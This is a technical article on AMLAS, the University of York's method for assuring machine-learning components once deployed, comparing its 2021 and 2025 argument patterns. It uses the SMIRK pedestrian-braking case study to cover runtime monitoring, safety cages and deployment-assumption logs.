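# Assuring the deployment and in-service monitoring of machine-learning components

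## What deployment assurance has to show

Machine-learning models now do perception and diagnosis in cars, aircraft and hospitals, where a wrong output can injure people. Before release, developers test such a model on data they kept out of its training. A good score is stronger evidence about the model than about the car or scanner that will contain it, because the installed model runs on another computer, takes its inputs from live sensors and acts through other equipment. Deployment assurance is the part of safety engineering that deals with this gap. The people responsible for a system must show with evidence that the system stays acceptably safe once the model is in place and in use.

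Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a method from the University of York whose last stage covers deployment assurance. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) is the first published version. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), a journal account of the method, rearranges that last stage.

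### Model, component and system

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) followed the 2021 guidance to build SMIRK, an automatic emergency system designed to brake for pedestrians on rural roads, and documented it fully in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator, and its makers warn against using it in a real vehicle.

The SMIRK braking system tracks objects ahead by radar and calculates the time to collision. If that time falls below four seconds, it passes the latest camera image to a neural network, which draws a box around anything it classes as a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then checks the detection, using a second network to reject images unlike the training data and a few hand-written rules to reject physically absurd detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes these checks, SMIRK brakes at full power.

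The *model* is the trained detection network, a file of about 14 megabytes. The *ML component* is the model together with the software and hardware that feed it inputs and pass on its outputs. In SMIRK, the component includes the safety cage. The *system* is the whole braking function, including its radar, camera and brakes, in a car with a driver.

The model and the component differ measurably in performance. Borg and colleagues limited false detections to 0.1% of images within 80 metres. On the verification data, the model alone produced 0.21% and failed, while the model with the safety cage produced 0.015%. Another requirement, as worded, allows two or more misses in at most 1% of runs of five consecutive images. The rate was 0.13% for the model alone and 2.3% with the cage. By that wording, the component failed a requirement that the model alone met, but Borg and colleagues recorded a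 pass because their results apply a limit of 3%.

### From a hazard to a number

Safety engineers start from hazards, the ways a system could contribute to harm. A workshop on SMIRK identified two hazards. The car might fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it might brake unnecessarily. Failure to brake is more severe, with a high risk of death, although the driver can still step in. An unnecessary emergency stop can also kill, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

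For the failure to brake, the *system safety requirement*, a condition that the whole system must meet to control the hazard, is that SMIRK shall start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Engineers cannot train a network directly on this requirement, so they assign part of it to the ML component, which must identify pedestrians whenever the radar indicates less than four seconds to collision. They then turn this into an *ML safety requirement*, which a tester can measure: the component may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, counted image by image.

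Each step down needs its own justification, and the last is the hardest to justify. Borg and colleagues took their 93% accuracy target from an example in the 2021 guidance and based the 7% limit on earlier research. They derived neither figure from a tolerable number of collisions. Paterson and colleagues sketch a more principled method for a stop-sign detector. They start with an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, perhaps set by comparison with a careful human driver, and then account for the number of signs on the road, the camera's frame rate and the braking distance. The resulting requirement is to detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres. They then restate this as a minimum mean average precision of 0.90, a standard score that combines missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes. The worked example gives no values for the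 intermediate quantities, so it only outlines the derivation. A model that passes verification may still be unsafe for road users if the required score was set wrongly.

### Claims, argument and evidence

AMLAS produces a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. It has claims, such as "the component meets its safety requirements"; evidence, such as test results; and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claims. Regulators in nuclear power, air-traffic control and medical devices already expect safety cases.

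Both versions of AMLAS present the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way to diagram arguments. Readers need to know only five of its elements to understand the diagrams.

| Element | What it holds | An example for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The component meets its safety requirements on the intended roads |
| Strategy | The way in which a goal divides into smaller goals | Argue about development and deployment separately |
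| Context | The conditions or documents that give a claim its meaning | Rural single-lane roads, clear daylight, at most 70 km/h |
| Justification | A reason for accepting a strategy or a choice | Why 25 test scenarios can stand for 2,430 possible combinations |
| Solution | Evidence | The results of those 25 tests |

A reader starts at the top goal and follows the strategies down until each branch ends in a solution. York supplies the diagrams as patterns, with blanks in curly brackets that developers fill in for their own system. The top pattern contains an explicit assumption that the system's safety engineers correctly identified the requirements assigned to the ML component. AMLAS does not test this assumption. If the engineers overlooked a hazard, the component can be unsafe even if every later stage succeeds.

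The method has six stages, each of which produces part of the argument:

1. *Safety assurance scoping* fixes which system safety requirements fall on the ML component, and in what system and environment.
2. *Safety requirements assurance* translates those requirements into measurable demands on the model and checks that the translation keeps their intent.
3. *Data management* specifies, collects and checks the data for training, internal testing and verification.
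4. *Model learning* produces candidate models and selects one that meets the requirements on the internal test data.
5. *Model verification* tests the selected model, independently of its developers, on data that played no part in its development.
6. *Model deployment* integrates the model into the system and argues that the safety requirements still hold there.

### Why a verified model is not yet a safe component

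Stage six begins after the model has met its ML safety requirements in stage five, but four things can still undo that result.

Developers usually train and verify a network on powerful machines, then install it on a small computer with different software libraries. Paterson and colleagues describe a network built with TensorFlow, a common machine-learning library, that must run in the vehicle on TensorFlow Lite, a lighter version. The conversion stores the network's weights at lower numerical precision, which may degrade its detections, so they repeat the verification tests on the target hardware. The network must also run fast enough on that hardware. SMIRK's component must process ten images a second, which leaves 100 milliseconds for each. The median in the simulator runs was 22 milliseconds, but the same network would need about 110 on a computer five times slower.

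The inputs in service may also differ from those in the verification data, and a verification result covers only inputs similar to that data. The 2021 guidance gives the example of an object classifier whose developers assumed good lighting. If someone later uses it at dusk, its classifications may no longer meet the safety requirements. SMIRK's assumptions are far narrower. Its developers trained the detector on three computer-generated adults and verified it on three other figures, in a landscape where only scripted objects appear. The requirements cover only upright pedestrians, so the tests did not measure whether SMIRK detects a person who has fallen on the road.

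Assurance also has to cover the parts around the ML component. SMIRK's detector receives an image only after the radar has reported an object on a collision course, so the detector cannot help if the radar misses a pedestrian. A part added for safety can also cause problems. The safety cage removed nearly all false detections, but it also rejected correct ones, raising the rate of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%, which is still within the 7% limit. However, once the cage rejects an object, it keeps rejecting that object whatever the later images contain. One wrong rejection can therefore prevent braking for a whole encounter, which a per-image miss rate does not reveal.

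Finally, errors remain after verification because the requirement permits them. A limit of 7% allows seven misses in a hundred images, and even an overall rate of 0.18% is compatible with a much worse rate in a situation that matters. Borg and colleagues broke their results down by type of image. Among pedestrians partly cut off by the edge of the picture, the model missed 165 of 1,031, or 16%, and with the safety cage the share was 22%. These are people entering or leaving the camera's field of view, including those stepping into the road from the side.

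The first two problems involve a mismatch between development and use, which engineers can look for by comparing their assumptions with what they find in use. The other two persist even when every assumption holds. Addressing them requires testing the assembled system and designing it to tolerate wrong outputs.

### Model errors and system failures

Errors in the model often do no harm, so the system is not simply less safe than its model. Testers of object detectors compare the predicted box with the true one by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. Borg and colleagues counted a detection as correct if the result was at least 0.5. Two of the examples they show scored 0.3 and 0.4 and were counted as false detections, although each box had a real pedestrian in it. If that pedestrian had been on a collision course, braking would have been the right response.

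Other errors are real, but the rest of the system catches them. The model mistook some simple shapes, such as pyramids, for people. The safety cage rejected all of these shapes in the verification data, and the car never braked in 13 simulated drives towards such objects. Hawkins and colleagues describe a case in which the model fails to detect a pedestrian for a few frames as the person passes behind an obstacle. A system that remembers its recent detections can ignore this gap, because people do not vanish.

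A car can also hit a pedestrian it has correctly detected. In 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, SMIRK detected the person in the first possible image every time and started to brake at once, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and braking cut the car's speed from 11 metres per second to 3.1 before the impact. In the other, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car hit them at 15.99. The short distance may not fully explain why the car slowed so little. At a combined speed of about 19 metres per second, the two would meet in roughly one second, and a second of full braking normally reduces a car's speed by far more than a hundredth of a metre per second. A delay between the brake command and the response of the simulated wheels would fit the figures, but it can't be confirmed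 from the published results.

The model made no errors in either collision. Both drives also met the system safety requirement, which covers only whether the car starts braking, not whether it stops in time. Neither the detection scores nor a check against the written requirement would have revealed the collisions. Borg and colleagues found them because they also recorded whether the car hit anyone, and at what speed.

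### What AMLAS covers, and when the stage applies

AMLAS has a narrower scope than its name suggests. Hawkins and colleagues wrote it mainly for *offline supervised learning*, in which developers finish training the model on labelled examples before it goes into use. They expect that parts of the guidance may also help with other methods, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Paterson and colleagues add that they are mainly concerned with traditional components, such as image classifiers, rather than generative models, such as large language models. In both versions the safety case covers only the ML component. Showing that the whole vehicle or clinical service is safe requires a wider case, built with other standards.

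The restriction to offline training helps with deployment because the installed model changes only when developers install an update. Both versions require them to repeat the deployment stage each time. For example, SMIRK's developers might retrain the detector to recognise distant children, whom it often misses. Borg and colleagues chose SMIRK's confidence threshold for accepting a detection, 0.448, to suit one trained model. A new model may distribute its confidence scores differently, so the old threshold could let through more false detections or discard more real pedestrians, even if the new model performs better on its own tests.

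## The deployment argument, claim by claim

Before a team repeats the deployment stage for an updated model, it has to establish which of the stage's two published versions it is following. The versions require different work and produce different records, which support different arguments.

In the 2021 guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, developers at this stage integrate the model into the system, test the result in a set of operational scenarios, and fill in the argument pattern. An operational scenario is a described sequence of events involving the system, its users and its surroundings, such as a self-driving car stopping at a red light. Integration is by far the largest activity. It includes connecting the model to its sensors and the rest of the system, checking that the computer is powerful enough, monitoring inputs, outputs and internal states, and designing the system to stay safe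 when the model is wrong. Developers record what they learn in an *erroneous behaviour log*, which lists the wrong outputs and faulty inputs they predict from earlier testing and grows in service as monitors detect more.

The 2025 paper describes four activities. Developers first record their *deployment assumptions*, which are what they assumed about hardware, software, sensors and inputs while building the model. They then compare the finished system's platform with that list, test the integrated component against a written plan, and fill in the pattern. Paterson and colleagues do not list integration as a separate activity, and their sixth stage has no erroneous behaviour log.

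| Number or label | 2021 guidance | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Activity 15 | Integrate the model | Capture deployment assumptions |
| Activity 16 | Test the integration | Validate the deployment platform |
| Activity 17 | Fill in the argument pattern | Test the integration |
| Activity 18 | None | Fill in the argument pattern |
| [DD] | Erroneous behaviour log | Deployment assumptions log |
| [EE] | Operational scenarios | Deployment platform specification |
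| [FF] | Integration testing results | Deployment validation report |
| [GG] | Blank argument pattern | Integration test plan |
| [HH] | Finished deployment argument | Integration testing results |
| [II] | None | Blank argument pattern |
| [JJ] | None | Finished deployment argument |

The shared labels can mislead anyone who reviews a safety case. In a project that followed the 2025 paper, record [DD] is a list of assumptions. An assessor who knows the 2021 guidance may open it and conclude that nobody tried to predict the model's errors. The claim numbers conflict too, since G6.3 is about operation in the 2021 guidance and about integration testing in the 2025 paper.

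Both documents also contain errors that would mislead a literal reader. The 2021 text for Activity 17 mistakenly repeats the text for the verification stage, so a team that followed it would produce a second verification argument and no deployment argument. The list of inputs and outputs at the start of the stage gives the correct records. The 2025 argument diagram labels the hardware specification [DD], which is the label for the assumptions log.

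York's website gives little indication of which version of AMLAS is current. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, the method's home page, dates its launch to 2022, a year after version 1, and gives no version number. *Download AMLAS*, on the same site, offers a single PDF with no version number beside it. The prototype software tool on the home page dates from May 2022, three years before the journal paper. A copy of the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues on a York staff page is labelled "Version 1, February 2021". The quickest way to identify any other copy is to count its activities, since the 2021 guidance has 17 and the 2025 paper has 18. A safety case should name the version it follows, because a link to York's website does not identify the version.

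### The 2021 argument

With the diagram's boxes turned into sentences, the 2021 argument runs as follows.

- **G6.1:** the safety requirements allocated to the ML component still hold once the component is part of the system.
  - **G6.2:** they hold when developers run the integrated system through the operational scenarios. The evidence is the test results. If the tests used a simulator, G6.5 adds that the simulation represents the operational system well enough. A justification, J6.1, explains why these scenarios suffice.
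  - **G6.3:** they continue to hold during operation.
    - **G6.6:** the design tolerates the erroneous behaviour that developers have predicted, because the system monitors for it (G6.8) and responds acceptably when it occurs (G6.9). A justification, J6.2, explains why the developers have identified enough of it.
    - **G6.7:** the behaviour that people observe in operation continues to satisfy the requirements.

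The argument divides the top claim by time, into the moment of integration and everything after it, which leaves no gap. It is less clear which requirements the claim covers. Hawkins and colleagues describe them under G6.1 as requirements that the model has already satisfied, but in stage five the model satisfied ML safety requirements, such as SMIRK's limit of 7% on missed pedestrians. The integration activity checks the system safety requirements, such as starting to brake when a collision is imminent. A team that read G6.1 loosely could run the detector in the car, confirm its miss rate and stop there. That would not be enough, because the text of the activity requires results showing that the system safety requirements are met.

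Under G6.2, passed tests prove something only about the scenarios the team ran. Extending that conclusion to the rest of the system's life depends on J6.1, and extending it from the simulator to the road depends on G6.5. Running the same scenarios in the same simulator another thousand times strengthens neither. A team that isn't confident enough in J6.1 needs different scenarios, and one that isn't confident enough in G6.5 needs physical tests to compare with the simulated ones.

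G6.8 and G6.9 together claim that the system notices every predicted error that matters and responds acceptably each time. For this to ensure that predicted errors do not breach a requirement, as G6.6 claims, the system must also notice each error early enough to respond. G6.8 requires the system to identify a dangerous error "if it occurs during operation", without setting a time limit. SMIRK uses its camera only when less than four seconds remain before a collision. An alarm that takes three seconds would satisfy G6.8, but a response that works well with four seconds left may be useless with one. Separate teams could therefore test each claim and find it true, yet the system could still respond too late in the car.

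The argument's second omission is false alarms. G6.9 covers the response to an error that has happened, but a monitor can also trigger a response when the model is right, and that response may cause harm. SMIRK's safety cage rejected some correct detections and so raised the rate of missed pedestrians. Developers can repair the argument by treating the monitor as part of the ML component, as SMIRK's developers did. The monitor's false alarms then count as erroneous outputs and belong in the log with a response of their own. G6.8 does not require developers to include the monitor in the component.

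The pattern also fits awkwardly with one of the guidance's own examples of tolerance. Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that is right in 80% of images, in a car that decides whether someone is present by the majority result over a series of consecutive images. The design tolerates a wrong result in one image without a monitor detecting it or any special response. To fit this design into the pattern, a developer has to describe the vote as monitoring and the majority decision as the response. This stretches the terms, but does no harm as long as the safety case also argues that errors in successive images don't tend to occur together. The vote depends on that assumption, which fails when, for example, a parked van hides a pedestrian in every image of the series.

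### Errors that nobody listed

G6.8 and G6.9 cover only the erroneous behaviour that developers have identified. An error missing from the log may have no monitor and no designed response, so both claims can be true even if that error injures someone. The branch therefore depends most on J6.2, the justification that developers have identified enough, but the pattern gives J6.2 no sub-claims or evidence.

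The log is hard to complete because its sources cover only situations that somebody thought to include. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to predict wrong outputs from internal testing and verification, and to add what they learn from integration tests. SMIRK's tests contained only upright pedestrians, so no test result could have added "misses a person who has fallen" to its log. Analysis of the whole system can fill some of these gaps, and the guidance suggests it as support for J6.2. Participants in a hazard workshop might well have raised the fallen pedestrian, since they are not limited to the images in a data set.

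This problem has occurred in a hospital setting. Paterson and colleagues report on a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer, now in clinical trials and clinical use, whose developers had applied AMLAS. Deployment revealed hazardous conditions that nobody had identified during design. In one of them, the system correctly classified the tissue as positive but marked too little of it on the tissue map. In a log organised around false positives and false negatives, this case would have appeared as a correct result. The discovery led to a re-evaluation of the original hazard analysis. This is a single case, reported in two sentences, and it provides no estimate of how often such surprises occur. It does show that a team can follow the method and still overlook a kind of error, which is worse than underestimating how often a known kind occurs.

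In the guidance's defence, the same objection applies to every safety argument built on a list of hazards, and no analysis can prove such a list complete. Hawkins and colleagues at least give the premise its own label, which shows an assessor what to question. They can ask who compiled the log, which methods they used, how many entries came from analysis and how many from tests, and whether the last round of work still turned up new kinds of error, which would mean the list is probably incomplete.

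Developers can also build monitors that do not depend on the list. The guidance mentions statistical checks on whether inputs resemble the training data, and monitors that use the model's own confidence in its output. The statistical checks can react to a strange input that nobody foresaw, but they can miss an error on an input that looks ordinary. SMIRK's safety cage examines only detections, so it raises no alarm when the network misses a pedestrian altogether. General monitors reduce the set of unlisted errors that can do harm, but J6.2 still has to account for the rest.

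The last defence against an unlisted error is to notice it in service, which is the subject of G6.7.

### The claim left to other guidance

Hawkins and colleagues cover G6.7 in a single clause. They add that a complete safety case would need argument and evidence for it, and refer the reader to York's Body of Knowledge, an online collection of guidance on assuring robots and autonomous systems, without citing a particular entry.

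The entry closest to the subject is only partly written. A 2024 copy of the index page, the Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *2.6 Handling change during operation*, marks guidance as available for monitoring a system in operation but not for defining the response. The monitoring entry, from the University of York, advises developers to identify and monitor the assumptions and context in their safety case that could become false during operation, such as the minimum lighting that a visual sensor needs. This is sound advice, but it addresses a different problem from G6.7, because a car can miss more pedestrians than its requirement allows even when the light is perfect and every assumption holds.

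The response entry, the University of York's *2.6.2 Defining safe system response to changes*, and the university's *3.2.1 Managing failures of machine learned elements* both still read "To be determined" under practical guidance in August 2026. The entry that would have helped most with J6.2 is the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *3.1.6 Identifying machine learning deviations*, whose objective is to find how a learned component might depart from its required behaviour. It also read "To be determined" in 2024 and in July 2026.

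Contributors wrote some guidance for particular industries. The healthcare part of the University of York's *2.6 Handling change during operation* comes from a demonstrator project and starts from the observation that care is highly dynamic and that good outcomes depend on human decisions. For road vehicles, Gadd, in *2.6*, names weather, lighting, moving objects and the vehicle's internal settings as sources of change, and first proposes sensing that these changes do not affect. Better sensing supports the claim that the design is robust, but it does not show operators whether last month's miss rate stayed within the limit.

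The reference therefore helps a team decide what to monitor, but gives no general guidance on identifying ML failures or responding to them. The team will have to construct the argument for G6.7 itself, starting with what to measure and how much driving or how many patients it needs for a meaningful result.

G6.7 is also hard to support because it is a claim about observed behaviour, and on the day of first release nobody has observed any. No entry could remove this difficulty. A trial in a controlled setting can supply a little evidence. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a retinal diagnosis system that advises clinicians for six months while they keep the final decision. However, clinicians can override the system during the trial, so the conditions differ from those of later, more independent use. Before release, a developer can honestly claim at most that a process exists to collect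 the observations and act on them.

### The 2025 argument

Paterson and colleagues word their claim about operation this way, as a claim about a process. Their full argument is shorter than the earlier one.

- **G6.1:** the deployment of the ML component satisfies the system safety requirements allocated to it.
  - **G6.2:** where the hardware or software differs from what developers assumed, the difference does not compromise those requirements. The evidence is the deployment validation report.
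  - **G6.3:** integration testing shows that the deployment is sufficient. This divides into a claim that the tests are adequate to ensure that the assumptions about the target system hold (G6.5, with the test plan as evidence) and a claim that the component passes them (G6.6, with the results as evidence).
  - **G6.4:** a through-life assurance process will ensure that people acceptably manage any assumption that fails during operation.

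G6.1 refers explicitly to the system safety requirements, which removes the earlier ambiguity, but the evidence in the worked example does not fully support a claim about those requirements. Paterson and colleagues rerun the verification tests for their stop-sign detector on the deployment hardware, and those tests measure only ML safety requirements. If developers set the ML safety requirements too leniently in stage two, the detector passes in both the laboratory and the vehicle, and repeating the tests does not protect against the mistake.

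The same example shows that G6.2 and G6.3 are not independent. The validation step shows that the library differs from the one used in development, so G6.2 requires evidence that the difference is harmless. The rerun tests provide that evidence, and they also support G6.3. An assessor who sees two branches with separate documents should check whether both rely on the same test runs.

G6.3 is also narrower than its 2021 counterpart. Paterson and colleagues place system-level testing outside AMLAS, because any safety-related component needs it, and keep only the question of whether the platform has harmed the model's performance. The stage no longer includes operational scenarios or the explicit claim that a simulator is realistic. Only drives with the complete system revealed SMIRK's two simulated collisions, and rerunning verification images on the car's computer would not have exposed them.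 A project that follows the 2025 paper still needs such drives, but has to find the instruction to perform them in another document.

G6.4 changes the most. It keeps only the part of the 2021 claim about robust design that deals with assumptions becoming invalid. In one respect this is a better basis, because a list of assumptions can be shorter than a list of errors and still protect against more failures. An entry such as "used only in good light" covers every failure that darkness could cause, including those nobody has imagined, whereas an error log needs a separate entry for each.

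It does not protect against errors that occur while every assumption holds. SMIRK's detector, for example, missed many pedestrians at the edge of the picture even with the intended road, light and camera. That finding would clearly belong in the 2021 log, and G6.8 and G6.9 would require a monitor and a response. The 2025 diagram requires neither. In their text, Paterson and colleagues call for *online monitoring*, a continuous comparison of the component's performance with its safety requirements while the system runs. But although the strategy box at the top of the pattern is called an argument over "testing and monitoring", no claim in the pattern states that such monitoring exists or works, so a developer can fill in every blank without arguing that it does. The two logs are compatible, and a team would do well to keep both.

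G6.4 also has no evidence of its own. The three items of evidence in the diagram are the validation report, the test plan and the test results, all of which a team can complete before the system enters service. In their text, Paterson and colleagues propose the assumptions log as evidence that the monitoring requirements are complete and correct. A log can show that someone has assigned a monitor to each assumption it contains, but not that it contains every assumption that matters. The objection to J6.2 therefore applies here too, with unlisted assumptions in place of unlisted errors. The 2021 guidance at least calls for a justification at this point, whereas the 2025 diagram has none.

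Paterson and colleagues say it is still an open question how to develop monitoring that keeps the safety requirements and verification evidence valid throughout the system's life, and they plan to extend AMLAS to continuous assurance. G6.4 is best read as a commitment that the safety case has to support from elsewhere, with a named owner, a schedule of checks, authority to withdraw the system, and some record that the process has worked before.

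### Who answers for the response

The 2025 argument has no counterpart to G6.9, the claim that the system responds acceptably. Paterson and colleagues say the wider system's design must provide recovery when online monitoring finds a breach, for instance by switching to another component or mode of operation, according to the risk. For the argument about the whole system, they direct readers to two companion works from York. Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE) first appeared in 2022. The BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument followed in 2025, by a group that includes several of the AMLAS authors.

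SACE is a method for building the safety case of a complete autonomous system, such as a vehicle or a robot. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance*, it has eight stages and sits above AMLAS, which supplies the part of the case about the learned component. The current edition is version 1.1 of *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, July 2026). Paterson and colleagues cite the 2022 edition, so a team that combines the two methods should check that the references still match. The BIG argument also concerns the safety case for a whole AI system.

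The division of labour makes sense because a pedestrian detector cannot stop a car or wake a driver, and whether a response is acceptable depends on facts outside the detector. The Body of Knowledge likewise notes, in its unfinished entry on responses, that handing control back to a human operator may be the safest course after one change and unsafe after another. The 2021 guidance prescribes that handover for a car that loses daylight, so the ML team has to judge in its safety case whether the response is acceptable, a question it may know little about.

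Moving the claim creates a new boundary that somebody has to manage. The designers of the response need to know how often alarms will come, how late, and what each one implies about the model's output, and the ML team holds most of that information. Under the 2021 pattern, the two groups had to bring their work together in one argument. Under the 2025 pattern, the ML safety case's claim that the process will manage violations acceptably can rest on a response designed elsewhere, while the system safety case's claim that the ML component meets its requirements rests on AMLAS. Each document can look complete even if nobody has argued that the car stops in time.

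The paper's answer therefore works only if the system's safety case contains the missing claim, worded for the alarms that this component actually produces. The pattern does not enforce this condition. The ML safety case should also refer to the claim by name. Where no wider safety case exists, as with SMIRK, the 2021 pattern is safer to follow because it keeps the response in the argument.

### Reinforcement learning

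Both arguments assume a model trained on labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, the model learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions. Paterson and colleagues describe an early attempt to apply AMLAS to such a model without adapting it, in which Festor and colleagues used it on the AI Clinician. This system recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. The first two stages were the most difficult because clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what counts as unsafe treatment. AMLAS-RL, published in 2025, adapts the method for reinforcement learning.

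The sixth stage shows why an adaptation is needed. A stop-sign detector's output does not change the next image its camera records in any way that matters to a test, so developers can replay a fixed set of images on the new hardware and compare the scores. A policy's action, however, changes the situation in which it must act next. Replaying recorded situations can confirm that the converted policy still chooses the same actions in them, but not what happens when a slightly different choice leads to a situation outside the recording, where the next choice may differ more. The 2025 method of rerunning verification on the target platform is therefore too weak by itself. Integration tests must also let the policy act and then face the situations its actions produce, as the 2021 scenarios do.

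Those tests often take place in a simulator, and so does much of the training. The argument therefore depends more on G6.5, the 2021 claim that the simulation is representative. If the simulated tyres grip too well, a policy trained there may learn to brake late, and it will pass every test in the same simulator because the tests share the fault. An image classifier trained on real photographs has not learned from the simulator, so testing it in a flawed one can at least reveal a mismatch. Evidence for G6.5 has to come from outside the simulator if the policy was trained in it.

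The erroneous behaviour log changes as well. An image classifier is wrong when its output differs from the correct label, but there is often no single correct dose or steering angle, and a sequence of individually reasonable actions can end in harm. Developers therefore have to define errors over whole episodes, or as actions that cross set limits, before they can claim that a monitor would detect them. The rule that developers repeat the stage for every update also no longer works if the policy keeps learning after release, because the model then changes without anyone installing a new version.

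## Deployment assumptions and the platform the model runs on

A *deployment assumption* is something developers took as true while building the model and that the safety argument depends on. Developers who follow the 2025 version compile their log of these assumptions from the system description they used in stage one. In the 2021 version, Hawkins and colleagues also ask developers to record key assumptions and monitor them in operation, but provide no separate record for this.

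An assumption differs from a requirement in that nobody has the job of making it true. "The camera shall deliver ten images a second" is a requirement, and a carmaker can reject a camera that fails it. "Pedestrians stand upright" is an assumption, because no one can oblige them to. The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions under which the system is meant to operate, such as rural roads in clear daylight at up to 70 km/h. Developers choose the ODD, so it cannot turn out false, but they may be wrong to assume that people will use the car only within it.

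Developers can sometimes turn an assumption into a requirement. For example, a camera-based component may assume a clean windscreen. If the carmaker fits a washer to clean the glass in front of the camera, keeping that glass clean becomes a requirement on the washer, with its own tests and someone responsible for it.

Assumptions fall into four groups: the platform (computer and software), the surrounding system (sensors and other parts), the distribution of inputs, and the users and organisations involved. Paterson and colleagues do not list users and organisations, although the 2021 guidance has good examples in its first stage. A model that predicts deaths among intensive-care patients with COVID-19 is highly sensitive to the hospital's admission criteria, which vary with demand and capacity. The safety of a cancer-screening system depends on how closely an independent clinician checks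 its output. A team that builds its log from a purely technical description will probably miss both of these assumptions.

### A log for the pedestrian detector

The entries below illustrate what a log could contain for a detector like SMIRK's.

| Assumption | Why safety depends on it | How to observe it | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Platform:* the installed model detects the same pedestrians as the verified one | The verification results describe the original model | Run both on the same images before each release | Hold the release and verify the installed model |
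| *Platform:* each result arrives within 100 milliseconds of its image | A late detection leaves less road for braking | Compare the time stamps of image and result | Discard the late result; if delays persist, switch the function off and tell the driver |
| *Surrounding system:* the radar reports every object on a collision course | The detector receives no image until the radar reports something | Run the detector on a sample of images regardless of the radar | Warn the driver and service the radar |
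| *Inputs:* people stand out clearly in daylight images | The training images show nothing else | Light level, position of the sun, share of overexposed pixels | Tell the driver that the function is unavailable |
| *Inputs:* pedestrians are upright | The training images contain no others | No sensor can check it; study reports of accidents and near misses | Tell drivers about the limit, collect new images and retrain |
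| *Users:* the driver keeps watching the road | The hazard analysis counts on the driver to step in | A camera facing the driver | Alert the driver, but leave emergency braking on |

The last response shows why a log needs more than a list of alarms. Switching off emergency braking makes sense when the camera is blinded, but a distracted driver especially needs it. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to link each possible violation to the system safety analysis, which should reveal such conflicts.

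Each entry also needs to state a measurable condition, since two engineers may disagree about what counts as "good lighting". Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, derive such conditions for an automated parking system. They start from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian hidden by an object, and trace the events that lead to it. They then list the conditions that influence each event and give each condition a unit and a range. Fog, for example, has five classes by visibility, the worst being below 60 metres. Because this method ties every condition to a hazard, it also supplies the second column of the log.

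The limits of the operational design domain (ODD) are then refined by fitting decision trees to simulated drives. Engineers should review such limits before using them, because in the published example a car travelling at 60 km/h in dry weather can satisfy both a rule that places it inside the ODD and another that places it outside.

### Why a light sensor misses low sun

In the 2021 example, a car starts handing control back to the driver when the measured light level falls below a set limit. This works at dusk, but not when the car is driving towards a low sun. The light level is then well above the limit, but part of the camera image is overexposed, and a person in front of the bright area may be hard to distinguish.

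The sensor measures how much light reaches the car, but the detector needs contrast between a person and the background. Both decline at dusk, so light level is then a reasonable substitute for contrast. In glare, there is plenty of light but little contrast. An upper limit on light would not solve this problem, because the midday sun is even brighter and usually harmless to a camera that points along the road.

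Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance list the sun's height and direction separately from illumination. Their brightest class of ambient light starts at about 108 lux and has no upper bound, so it does not distinguish a low sun ahead from a high one. A car can calculate the sun's position relative to its heading, and software can count overexposed pixels. The log should state the assumption as visible contrast, which is what the model needs, and list the light level as one way to observe it. If the assumption is "enough light", a reviewer has no reason to ask about glare.

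### Assumptions that are unwritten or unobservable

Developers can log only the assumptions they notice, and many enter through data and code without anyone choosing them. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, measured how image-recognition models behave on different chips for cars and other devices. Resizing and cropping the images differently changed a model's accuracy by 1.07 percentage points, about nine times the effect of compressing the model. Few developers would consider their cropping code a safety assumption. Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues (2023), in *FetaFix*, describe a model that accepted images of the wrong size without warning, with a 37% discrepancy in the resulting labels.

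Testers can find unwritten assumptions by looking for whatever stayed constant during development. If every image came from the same type of camera, mounted at the same height, and was resized by the same code, the model may depend on all three. Testers can change one at a time and see whether the detections change. Hawkins and colleagues apply similar reasoning to cancer screening, where performance may vary between X-ray devices, so developers have to define which devices are allowed. This search will still miss properties that nobody recorded, such as the clothing of the people in the images.

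Other assumptions are known but impossible to check while the car is moving. A detector that cannot recognise a fallen person cannot report that one is lying in the road. The car can detect that the radar has missed an object only if another sensor picks up that object, and that sensor will also miss some objects.

This is a problem for G6.4, the 2025 claim that a through-life process will manage violated assumptions acceptably, because people cannot manage violations they don't know about. Sometimes they can ask about an assumption instead of measuring it. For example, a hospital can report its admission criteria every month, even though no scanner detects them. Developers may also be able to remove the dependence on an assumption, for example by running the detector on every image instead of waiting for the radar. Otherwise, they need pre-release evidence that violations are rare or harmless,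 or must narrow the claim. Writing "none" in the observation column at least shows an assessor where the argument relies on judgement.

### Whether an ODD can describe images

Several of these assumptions concern the ODD, and researchers disagree about how well anyone can specify one for a model that reads images. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) work on a system that finds runways in images taken during landing. They point out that developers usually turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the task's operating conditions. If so, any written ODD for the model will be incomplete.

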